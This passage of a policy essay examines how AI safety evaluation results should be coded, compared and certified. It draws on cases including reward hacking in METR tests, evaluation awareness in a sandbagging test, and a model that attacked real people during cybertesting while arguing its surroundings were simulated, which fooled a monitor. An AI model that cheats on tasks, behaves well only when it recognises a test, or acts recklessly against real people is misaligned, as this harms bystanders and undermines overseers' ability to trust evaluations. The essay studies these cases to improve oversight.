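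| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

With a 12-hour limit and no guard band, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass only under METR's standard method. That method makes sense for measuring what a model has demonstrably done, but it is lenient in a safety test, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Discarding the cheating runs avoids assuming that the model couldn't have, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

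METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. An accurate coded record would list the time-horizon test as undetermined and include the other evidence behind the verdict.

Cheating can be evidence about the model as well as a reason to doubt its score. METR (2025) attributed reward hacking in its tests to misalignment because the models knew the behaviour was unwanted. It also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat. If a record listed cheating only as a validity problem, the score would be corrected but the evidence about the model's character would be lost.

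### Awareness without underperformance

In Apollo's sandbagging test of GPT-5.5, the model had an incentive to score below 50 per cent, because a high score might lead its developer to remove the capability or block its release. It scored 99.6 per cent. But in 52 per cent of the samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that this was an alignment test, and in some samples it identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. That share was zero in the version without the incentive.

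A pass-fail result would correctly show that the model did not sandbag. A second code, for evaluation awareness, would show that the model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. Readers would also need the figure for that particular test, since only 22.1 per cent of samples across all of Apollo's tests showed signs of evaluation awareness.

Even if every wrong answer had come from the 48 per cent of samples without signs of awareness of being tested, GPT-5.5 would still have scored about 99.2 per cent on them, so its good result doesn't depend on the samples in which it mentioned being tested. The result could still depend on awareness that the model never put into words, which no reason code based on its written reasoning would detect.

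Apollo made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade news site Forkast quotes its warning that a fall in spoken awareness may mean only that the awareness has become "less visible to evaluators". Similarly, METR would be more concerned if future models showed far fewer harmful tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

Evaluation awareness should have its own code. It is not one of OpenAI's five hazards, though the playbook defines it and recommends that evaluators check for it. Filing Apollo's result under sandbagging would attribute behavior to the model that Apollo did not observe, and leaving it out would make the evidence look stronger than it was.

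### When the explanation changes

Anthropic's three incidents show that an early reason code can be accurate and still mislead. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that the company had told its models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them a connection. Anthropic judged the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure.

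On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced a deeper analysis. Anthropic reported the results on 9 September, along with a fourth incident. It now identified two faults in the models: biased reasoning, which led them to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It regretted having made strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them.

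The transcripts of the three incidents were the same as in July, but Anthropic had studied them in more ways, including by restarting the models partway through a transcript and editing the evidence they saw. In the worst of the three, clearer signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A code assigned in July for a misconfigured test would still have been correct, but anyone who took it for the whole explanation would have missed the evidence about the models.

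In October, Anthropic and UK AISI published separate analyses of another incident, from the institute's own tests in July, in which Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. They largely agreed about what had happened. In 122 runs involving several models, UK AISI had counted 19 unsanctioned actions, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine such runs by Mythos 5. These figures are consistent because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions.

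Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. According to Brinsa, when Anthropic replayed the situation, its newer models started the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic doubted that awareness of being tested explained the difference. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company suggested better training might have contributed. UK AISI had found that newer Anthropic models mentioned being evaluated far more often, and could not rule out that they were merely being cautious. Both positions are reasonable, but UK AISI's is the safer basis for a verdict because it doesn't count an unexplained improvement as progress.

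So the same evaluators can agree closely on what a model did and still disagree about why. A record should have one field for the observed behaviour and another for its suspected cause. UK AISI made a similar division. It covered the events and its own security failings in an earlier report, then examined the model's alignment in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

### Do graders agree?

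Simple agreement between graders can be misleading when a failure is rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 runs for cheating, but only five of the runs are the same. They agree on 90 per cent of the runs, yet they would agree on 82 per cent if they flagged runs at random. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

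If reviewers agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 82% by chance, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Publishers of coded results should report this figure for every code, because reviewers may agree easily about refusals and hardly at all about recklessness.

The published evidence is thin and mostly concerns whether a failure occurred, which is easier to judge than its cause. FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of failed ones. The share of their flags that are right depends on how common successful attacks are. If 1,000 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the graders flag 764 of them and about 207 harmless ones, so 79 per cent of the flags are right. If only 100 are harmful, they flag about 76 of those and 228 harmless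 ones, so about 25 per cent of the flags are right.

Severe failures are rare, which also makes graders hard to test. Mowshowitz noted in *GPT 5.5* that OpenAI reported only 21 transcripts when it measured how well classifiers recognise a serious level of misbehaviour. A grader that recognised all of 21 severe cases could still miss up to 13 per cent of such cases in general, at 95 per cent confidence.

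People usually check what the software finds. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may involve cheating, and that several human reviewers then examine those runs. This review should remove many false alarms, but it can't catch cheating in runs that were never flagged, however well the reviewers agree.

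Anthropic's July review is an example. It covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a set that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. That search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Graders can also agree with each other and both be wrong. One of Anthropic's monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Two graders that relied on the same argument would probably have agreed perfectly. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid justifications of this kind. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack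 would harm real people. Graders should therefore code a model's actions before reading its explanation, and test their labels against cases with a known answer.

### Objections to a fixed vocabulary

Most serious failures have several causes. XenoSpectrum reports that in UK AISI's tests, the instructions for some tasks prohibited the only intended route, and Mythos 5 tried to attack that route anyway in 7 of 10 such runs. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the institute also accepted that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour it saw in July. A record can list several codes, but it is harder to decide whether one cancels another, since a developer could argue that a broken task makes the whole run invalid. That argument is fair for a capability score, but the run still shows whether the model respects limits. Järviniemi and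 colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation.

Developers also have an incentive to choose the mildest code that fits. Anthropic's July explanation was more favorable to its models than its September one. The company attributed the difference to its wish to disclose quickly, and it published the correction itself, so the first explanation need not have been self-serving. Even so, a developer should not be the only one to assign codes to its own failures. Anthropic has since given METR broad access to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Outsiders who assign codes need freedom to publish as well as access. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Where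 developer and evaluator disagree, the record could show both codes and who assigned each.

A short code can also look more certain than the judgement behind it. Anthropic's September analysis rated aspects of each model's conduct on a colour scale from red to green and called the ratings subjective. Some rested on evidence from inside the model that only "weakly" supported them. Adding a confidence level to each code would preserve that uncertainty, provided the levels have a defined meaning. If a developer marks 100 codes as 80 per cent certain, later investigation should find about 80 of them correct, and outsiders could eventually check whether it did.

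A record of Anthropic's July incidents might then have looked like this, with fictional codes and confidence levels.

| Date | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July | Behaviour: UNAUTHORISED-ACCESS | 99% |
| 30 July | Test: MISCONFIGURED | 99% |
| 30 July | Cause in model: UNDETERMINED | None given |
| 9 September | Cause in model: BIASED-REASONING, RECKLESSNESS | 80% |

The September entry replaces the undetermined one, which stays visible with its date. But revisions help only readers who see them. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, is dated 1 September and gives misconfiguration as the cause. A database that copied the codes would need a link to the original record and a way to update itself.

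Evaluators already reach results like the "undetermined" outcome in UKAS's rules. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a one-line finding for each model Apollo has tested, and the entry for Claude Opus 4.6 is that Apollo declined to provide any formal assessment. The entry gives no reason, so readers can't tell whether the cause was the model, the test or the time available. An "undetermined" code should come with a reason, and it should never support a pass, or developers would have an incentive to leave awkward questions unanswered.

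No list of codes will cover every failure. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic later concluded that the incidents involved kinds of misalignment it had already described in system cards, but in more severe forms. Suitable codes could therefore have existed, but nothing in the test results would have justified assigning them at that severity. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

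Coders need an "other" code with a free-text description for new kinds of failure. Software can count these entries but can't interpret the descriptions. If the same description keeps appearing, the next version of the vocabulary can give that failure its own code. Older records will lack the new code whether or not the failure occurred, so coders have to note in each record which version they used.

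## Do published reasons make results comparable?

Two fictional models, Heron and Egret, both passed their intrusion tests against a limit of 20 per cent of tasks solved. Heron solved 12 per cent of its tasks and Egret solved 14 per cent of its own. The testers worked under different conditions, so a reader cannot conclude from the verdicts that the models are equally safe, or from the scores that Heron is slightly safer. The coded records show most of the differences in conditions, but a reader can correct for only some of them.

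### What has to be the same

Six conditions have to match before two results can show which model is safer.

| Condition | Heron | Egret | Can a reader correct for a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | NI-1, safeguards off | NI-2, filter on | Only if the difference is in the limit |
| Tasks | 200 | 100 | Only if other models have taken both tests |
| Harness | Elicitation level 2 of 3 | Not stated | No |
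| Budget | Not stated | 50 million tokens | Only downwards |
| Scoring | Refused tasks count as unsolved | No refusals | Often, from counts or transcripts |
| Decision rule | Fixed acceptance limit of 15% | Guard band of 1.645u | Yes, from the counts |

Different decision rules are the easiest to correct for, because a regulator with both sets of counts can apply one rule to both models. Egret's rule would give Heron an acceptance limit of 16.2 per cent, and Heron's rule would give Egret one of 15 per cent, so both would still pass. Different tolerance limits are just as easy to correct for if the developers publish scores. If a third developer set its tolerance limit at 40 per cent, a model that solved 30 per cent could get the same "met" as Heron, although it would have failed Heron's requirement.

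Evaluators can recalculate a score for a smaller token budget but not for a larger one, because a run that stopped at 5 million tokens does not show what the model would have done with 50 million. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, took runs capped at 2.5 million and 5 million tokens and calculated the scores under smaller caps, counting only the successes that fit within them. This method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under a smaller cap.

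Comparing results from different tasks requires something that links the tasks. Batzner and colleagues analysed three otherwise incomparable benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability. The method can put two tests on one scale only if some models have taken both or some questions appear in both. Developers' private tests of dangerous capabilities rarely meet either condition, since each developer mostly tests its own models.

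Even when all six conditions match, results can differ by chance. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a case in which the estimated effect of a change went from +23.3 to −9.3 percentage points between nominally identical repetitions. The paper's rule is not to report an improvement smaller than the spread between repeats. Comparisons of safety results need a similar rule, but the spread cannot be calculated from the record of a single run.

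### One model, two scores

In 2023, readers of a public leaderboard noticed that its top model, LLaMA 65B, scored much lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, than its developers had published. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, tested eight models with three programs that all used the same multiple-choice questions. Its article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software used to run the test.

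| Program | What counts as the model's answer | LLaMA 65B | Falcon-40B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test code | The most probable of the four letters | 63.6% | 55.8% | 26.2% |
| Stanford's HELM | The letter the model writes | 63.7% | 57.1% | 25.6% |
| EleutherAI's harness, January 2023 | The most probable of the four full answers | 48.8% | 52.7% | 33.3% |

The prompts also differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the options. LLaMA 65B scored higher than Falcon-40B under the first two programs and lower under the third. If MMLU had measured something dangerous and the maximum acceptable score had been 50 per cent, LLaMA 65B would have passed with EleutherAI's program and failed with the other two.

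If the record had named the program and its version, readers would have known not to compare the scores, but not how to convert one into the other. No single correction exists, because EleutherAI's program lowered LLaMA 65B's score by about 15 points and raised GPT-NeoX-20B's by about 7. Transcripts would not have helped either, because they do not contain the probabilities of the answers the model did not write. EleutherAI's contributors fixed the discrepancy by rewriting their program to match the original.

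### How often sources disagree

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited how often published results include the settings a reader would need. (The project is separate from the EvalCards template.) They took results from the Every Eval Ever database, matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, and added descriptions of both. By June 2026 they had 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Software then checked each entry, meaning one model's result on one benchmark by one metric.

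Of 50,461 entries, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic field needed to repeat the test. Most benchmarks have only two such fields, the temperature (how random the model's answers may be) and the maximum length of an answer. Agent tests need more, including the limits on each attempt, which none of their entries gave. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers filled in none of the basic fields and outside evaluators filled in 16.6 per cent.

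Readers can seldom check one source against another, because 98.2 per cent of the model-benchmark pairs have results from only one party. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark and metric. In 94 of them (51.9 per cent), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5 per cent of the metric's range. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, three organisations gave GPT-5 scores from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent.

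There are several reasons for caution about the 51.9 per cent figure. Among all pairs with more than one reporter, only 7.2 per cent diverged, presumably because most had no scores on a common metric to compare. The 5-point threshold also does not allow for chance variation. If two laboratories each tested the same model on a fresh set of 100 tasks, and its true success rate was 14 per cent, their scores would differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. The software matched benchmark names correctly in only 77.4 per cent of a sample, so some of the disagreements may be between scores from different tests. In the audit's most extreme example, one source gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9 per cent and another gave it 61.8 per cent, but these may be scores for different models, since Llama 3.2 came in several sizes.

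Most of the benchmarks in the sample measure general capabilities, and Reuel and colleagues do not judge whether any score is safe enough, so their audit cannot show how often safety verdicts conflict. It does give reason to be suspicious of verdicts that rest on similar runs, particularly of agents, where an unreported budget can decide the outcome. Developer-only reporting was rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8 per cent against 15.1 per cent for agent benchmarks. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders can run a public test of whether a model refuses harmful requests, but usually not a developer's private test for help with bioweapons.

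A blank field can also mean that the database missed a setting that the original source published. The audit measured how rarely evaluators publish their settings, but it did not test whether scores agree better when they do. This second limitation matters more for choosing between pass-fail and reason-coded results.

### Comparing models or finding their limits

Complete settings would still leave a choice about what the settings should be. OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators distinguishes three kinds of claim, each of which needs a different harness:

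- **Capability under strong elicitation.** The model can do something when testers try hard to draw it out. They should use the best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.
- **Controlled comparison.** One model outperforms another under a shared setup. Testers should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or set of harnesses for every model.
- **Safeguard robustness.** The protections withstand a given kind of attacker. Testers should mount the strongest attack that such an attacker could credibly make.

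A shared harness makes it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models, but it can leave out a feature that one of them needs. GPT-5.5 does better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condenses earlier work to keep the relevant parts available, so a plainer harness would understate what it can do. No single harness suits every model, either. Batzner and colleagues found that on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing scientific results, switching from a purpose-built harness to Claude Code substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Claude Opus and lowered that of another.

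Suppose model A solves 10 of 100 dangerous tasks and model B solves 13 when both use the same harness. When each uses its best harness, A solves 26 and B solves 14. The controlled comparison correctly shows that B did better under equal conditions. But for a requirement with a 20 per cent limit, the second pair of scores matters, because an attacker will choose the harness that works. Under Egret's decision rule, A fails and B passes.

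Both kinds of test are useful if evaluators record which one they ran. OpenAI cites METR's time-horizon tests as a good controlled comparison because METR uses one set of tasks, one scoring method and a small set of harnesses for each batch of estimates. When METR enlarged the task set and moved to different testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models. Re-evaluation is expensive, but without it a jump in the estimates from one model to another could have come from the software.

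OpenAI suggests its own coding tool, Codex, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Codex is open source, so anyone can inspect it, but OpenAI presumably developed it with its own models in mind. A rival's model could score lower with Codex for reasons unrelated to ability. In a dangerous-capability test, a lower score would make the rival look safer, so the bias would not necessarily help OpenAI, but it would still distort the comparison. Using several harnesses, which OpenAI also allows, would reduce the problem.

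### How laboratories come to agree

Laboratories that measure mercury in water faced a similar problem, and metrologists have three main tools for it. A reference material is a sample with a known value, such as water with a certified concentration of mercury. A laboratory that gets the wrong reading knows that its method is at fault. In an interlaboratory comparison, an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, each of which reports a value and an expanded uncertainty U. A common test of whether two results agree is

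E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

where a value of E between −1 and 1 counts as agreement. The third tool is mutual recognition. In 1999, national metrology institutes agreed to accept each other's calibration certificates, on the condition that each institute takes part in such comparisons and has its quality system reviewed. A buyer in one country can then rely on a measurement made in another without repeating it.

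AI has the beginnings of the first two. A model with open weights is a convenient reference material because it does not decay and every laboratory can use an identical copy. In late 2024, the US, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes all tested one such model, Llama-3.1 405B, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports scores of 96.4 per cent from the United States, 94.8 from Britain and 89.9 from Singapore.

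Singapore gave no uncertainty, but sampling error on the test's 1,319 questions would be about 0.8 points. That makes E about 3.4 for the American and Singaporean results, a clear disagreement. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the disagreement to differences in their token limits and in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2, which lowers E to about 0.1. The British and American scores remained 1.6 points apart, at the edge of agreement. Even this overstates their agreement, because all three institutes used the same questions, so much of the sampling error should have been common to them.

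A coded record might well have missed why the scores differed. All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples, so the fields for those settings would have matched. A field for the token limit would have shown one difference, but the other was in the code that read the answers, and the record would have shown it only by identifying the exact version of that code. Even then, someone would have had to read the transcripts to learn which score was wrong.

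The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts for a second test, which measured reading comprehension. Scores ranged from 73.3 in Britain, where the prompt had basic instructions and no worked examples, to 82.7 in the United States, where testers had spent more time improving the prompt. None of the scores was a mistake, but for a dangerous capability the highest would be the most relevant, and averaging the three would hide it.

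### Joint tests of agents

The network held two more exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the second, which tested safeguards in ten languages. The third dealt with agents, and Seah and colleagues describe how the institutes tried to define a pass. Refusing a malicious request counted as a pass, but refusing a harmless one counted as a failure, even if the refusal had protected the agent from a hidden malicious instruction. On some tasks, an agent also failed if it could not use its tools. A single pass rate therefore mixed caution, carelessness and incompetence, so Seah and colleagues recommend a separate rate for each kind of scenario.

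The institutes gave each result a label similar to a reason code, naming a specific pass or fail scenario such as partial execution of a harmful task. They then compared labels from two AI judges with those of human annotators. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. These figures count only disagreements about pass or fail, so a judge's "complete execution" and a human's "partial execution" counted as agreement. Agreement on the reasons must therefore have been the same or lower. In one case a judge noted that the agent had started a harmful task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal. Two laboratories using different graders could publish different reasons for the same behaviour.

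Institutes from Britain, the EU and Australia set a common baseline for cybersecurity evaluations of ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same temperature and tools. They varied one setting at a time on two models. The choice of benchmark mattered most. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool made no significant difference, and a higher temperature lowered one model's performance. On the easier benchmark, about half of the 79 tasks were solved in some attempts but not others, so a comparison based on one attempt at each task would have depended heavily on luck.

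Doubling the token limit also made almost no difference, whereas far larger budgets did matter for the newer models that McFadyen and colleagues tested. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* warns that its result may not hold for more capable models. A list of required fields therefore needs regular revision, because a setting that can safely be left out of the records this year could determine verdicts next year.

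Mutual recognition is much further off. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya progressed from labelling outputs to designing tasks, but the published reports do not document it running a model. The United States helped lead the first exercise but did not participate in the third, although the testers used an American implementation of one benchmark. Mutual recognition would require each institute to show that it can get the right answer on its own, but the institutes divided up the work in these exercises. The exercises also used open or anonymous models and public tasks, so they provide little evidence of whether two institutes would reach the same verdict on a frontier model's most dangerous capabilities.

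### The case for one common test

If conditions matter this much, it may be better to fix them than to describe them. Suppose a standards body tested every model on the same tasks, with the same harness, budget and pass-fail rule, and published only "pass" or "fail". A buyer could compare any two models at a glance. A buyer who instead read detailed records of two developers' private tests would mostly learn why the results could not be compared. Helmet buyers already rely on standardized pass-fail tests, and they do not need to know how quickly each dummy head decelerated.

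Shared tests of AI models already exist. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes how the research centre ran the major models on MMLU with the same prompts, published every prompt and answer, and compared its scores with the developers' own. Claude needed different prompts, so the centre could not quite achieve identical conditions even on a multiple-choice test.

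The industry consortium MLCommons comes closer to a bare verdict, giving each model one of five grades, from "Poor" to "Excellent", overall and for each hazard. Llama 3.1 405B Instruct gets a "Good" overall in MLCommons' *French (France) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*. Readers can compare different models' grades within one hazard, but the same grade covers different scores across hazards because MLCommons sets the bands around a separate reference score for each. On a scale where 0 is best, "Good" covers scores from 4.9 to 14.7 for hate but from 15.1 to 45.2 for indiscriminate weapons, so a model graded "Good" for both is not equally safe in both areas.

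A shared test is better suited than detailed records to judging which of two models is safer, but a pass-fail verdict alone leaves out much of what the test measures. A model that solves 1 per cent of the tasks and one that solves 14 per cent may both pass. Near the limit, one of two equally capable models may also pass and the other fail by chance. Publishing the number of tasks each model solved would let readers see that the two were nearly equal, and would take almost no extra work.

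Laboratories that test under identical conditions also share any faults in the setup. In the third joint exercise, the models ran into bugs in the virtual machine on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Other laboratories using the same machine would probably have got similar scores and taken their agreement as confirmation. With a validity code for broken tasks, they would at least know where to look. For dangerous capabilities, a common test would also need a second run with the best harness for each model, and the verdict on whether a model is safe enough should come from that run.

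## Can a pass-fail verdict tell the public more than a detailed one?

The best argument for publishing only a pass-fail verdict is that the public can end up better informed overall if the lack of detail persuades more developers to take part. Publishing the number of dangerous tasks a model solved takes almost no extra work once the model has been tested, but a developer that expects an embarrassing number may refuse the test, and then the public learns nothing about that model. The argument is sound, but it depends on testing being both voluntary and expensive.

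### Why silence should give a firm away

Suppose four developers know how safe their models are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and can prove it at no cost. The models score 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. If all four stay silent, buyers can only assume the average, 0.5, so the developer at 0.9 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining three is about 0.37, so the developer at 0.6 publishes too. That leaves an average of 0.25, so the developer at 0.4 also publishes. The last developer can stay silent, but buyers now know its model is the worst.

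Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out the argument in 1981, and Asseyer and Weksler trace versions of it to 1978 in recent work on certification. If it held for frontier AI, developers would publish detailed results without regulation. The argument requires that proof be free, that buyers can trust it, and that they know a silent developer is withholding a result.

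Maricopa County in Arizona came close to meeting these conditions. From October 2011, its inspectors asked each restaurant just before a surprise inspection whether it wanted a hygiene grade from A to D, which the county would post online. The county published the detailed violations either way, so a restaurant that declined hid very little. Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* (2016) that restaurants accepted a grade in only 58 per cent of inspections, and that 49 per cent of those that declined would have got an A. Among the A restaurants, those with better online reviews and better past inspections were less likely to accept. The researchers think that the best restaurants declined to stand apart from those that needed an A to impress anyone. Some managers may have been out when the inspector called, but that would not explain why the better restaurants declined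 more often.

There are so few frontier developers that silence is easier to notice than it is among thousands of restaurants. This should help unravelling, in which developers disclose their results because buyers would take silence as a sign of a bad one. But the best-regarded developer might still skip a coarse grade that its weaker rivals advertise, and buyers often don't know which tests a developer has run.

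### When a pass draws in more firms

In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018) worked out what a certifier should publish if certification is voluntary, applicants bear a cost, as they usually do, and the certifier's only aim is to inform the public. Their analysis applies to any kind of quality, including safety.

Let a model's safety, q, be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The developer knows q, and getting certified takes time and trouble equivalent to c on the same scale. The public values a certified model at the average q for its published grade and an uncertified one at the average q of all uncertified models. The certifier wants to minimise the average squared error of these estimates. Without certification, the public assumes 0.5 for every model, and the average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

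Suppose the certifier publishes exact scores. If every developer below some level x stays away, the public values the absent models at x/2. A developer exactly at x is indifferent when

x − c = x/2, so x = 2c.

Only developers above 2c apply. The public knows their scores exactly, so all the error comes from the others:

∫₀²ᶜ (q − c)² dq = 2c³/3.

Now suppose the certifier publishes only "pass" for models above 0.5. The public values models that pass at 0.75 and the rest at 0.25. A pass is therefore worth 0.5 to the developer, so every developer with a model above 0.5 applies as long as c is at most 0.5. The error is 1/48, or about 0.021, for any c in that range.

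| Cost of certification | Exact scores: share applying | Exact scores: error | Pass-fail: share applying | Pass-fail: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 0.0007 | 50% | 0.021 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.018 | 50% | 0.021 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.043 | 50% | 0.021 |

When applying costs 0.4, pass-fail leaves half as much error as exact scores. A developer at 0.6 would not pay to have its exact score published, because it would be left with 0.2, less than the 0.4 at which the public would value it if it didn't apply. It would pay for a pass, which raises the public's valuation from 0.25 to 0.75. When applying costs 0.1, most developers would apply even for exact scores, which then leave about a thirtieth as much error as pass-fail. Pass-fail leaves less error than exact scores when the cost exceeds about 0.31.

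A mixed scheme that Harbaugh and Rasmusen call honours grading does even better in this example. The certifier publishes exact scores above 2c and a plain "pass" for everything between c and 2c, which reduces the error to c³/6. At a cost of 0.4, the error is 0.011, about half that under pass-fail. They prove that whenever certification costs anything, either pass-fail or honours grading informs the public best, and exact scores for everyone never do. Pass-fail can be the best scheme if low-quality products are common and certification is expensive. If high-quality products are common, exact scores may attract no applicants at costs where pass-fail still attracts some.

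An AI standards body could copy the honours scheme by publishing "met" for every model that passed and adding the score only for models well within the limit. Developers would have little reason to object, since the published scores would only make their models look better.

For a frontier developer, c, the additional cost of a standard record, is probably small next to the value of being trusted, because large companies already run these tests and publish model reports. Giving outsiders deep access costs more. A detailed result may also cost the developer more than a bare pass, for example by exposing it to lawsuits, whereas Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that the two cost the same. If a pass cost 0.2 and an exact score cost 0.35, exact scores would leave an error of 0.029, so pass-fail would inform the public better even though certification itself was fairly cheap.

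Squared error is a questionable measure when the harm is severe, because it treats overrating a dangerous model as no worse than underrating a safe one by the same amount. In the example, the most dangerous models also stay uncertified under every scheme, so the public cannot tell a model at 0.05 from one near the pass mark. No voluntary scheme of this kind will work if the main aim is to identify the worst models.

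Harbaugh and Rasmusen also take quality as fixed, but developers can make their models safer. Under pass-fail, a developer just above the mark gains nothing by improving further. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (2001), Albano and Lizzeri let the seller choose quality and found that a certifier raises it, though not to the level it would reach if buyers had full information.

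### When the certifier benefits from vagueness

Certifiers may also have self-interested reasons to reveal little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that a monopoly certifier can often earn the most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard.

In the example above, a profit-seeking certifier could pass everyone except the very worst. The public would then assume that any uncertified model was among the worst and value it at almost nothing, while valuing certified models at about 0.5. Nearly every developer would therefore pay a fee of almost 0.5 to be certified. The public would learn practically nothing, since the error would still be about 1/12. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

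Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly planned a single standards body, so this could become a practical concern. Even a body that didn't seek profit would want to keep nearly all its members certified if it depended on them for money. The absence of failures would not show which kind of certifier it was, since developers that expect to fail don't apply even to Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honest certifier. The pass mark is more informative, because the honest certifier in the example sets it in the middle of the range, while the profit-seeking one sets it near the bottom. A body that published only passes should therefore at least publish the pass mark and how it chose it.

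Another argument for vagueness comes from *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013), which finds that imprecise disclosure can sometimes keep a certifier honest when producers might bribe it. Imprecision can make honest certification more attractive to high-quality producers, which also encourages them to invest in quality. But the certifier still has to disclose some information, or producers have no reason to invest. This result applies to particular forms of bribery, and outside audits seem a more direct remedy for a body that its own members oversee.

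### When testing is compulsory

If every developer must be tested and the results must be public, pass-fail loses its advantage. The developer at 0.6 can no longer opt out, so pass-fail no longer brings in developers who would otherwise go untested. In the example, exact scores now leave no error, whatever certification costs, while pass-fail still leaves an error of 1/48.

Real labels fit this pattern. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found grading data for 174 voluntary environmental labels in rich countries. Only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five compulsory labels were exact or finely graded. Five compulsory labels is a small sample, but household appliances in the United States provide a close comparison. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected cost.

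In 2005, Congress directed the Federal Trade Commission to consider replacing the figures on EnergyGuide labels with stars. The commission reviewed the evidence, ran its own tests, and concluded that consumers learned most from exact information about costs. This is evidence against the argument, made by some defenders of coarse grades, that consumers cannot understand anything more precise. However, a safety score for an AI model is harder to interpret than an electricity bill, so the finding may apply only to readers who know what the score means.

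Hassabis's proposal would begin with voluntary testing and later make it compulsory. Pass-fail results might help recruit reluctant developers in the voluntary phase, but the leading companies have asked for testing, so they hardly need the incentive. Once passing was compulsory, pass-fail results could help recruit only developers that could still stay out, such as foreign companies that don't sell in the United States or laboratories that keep a model for internal use. A regulator could offer them a plain pass without reducing the detail it requires of everyone else.

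### Restaurant hygiene grades

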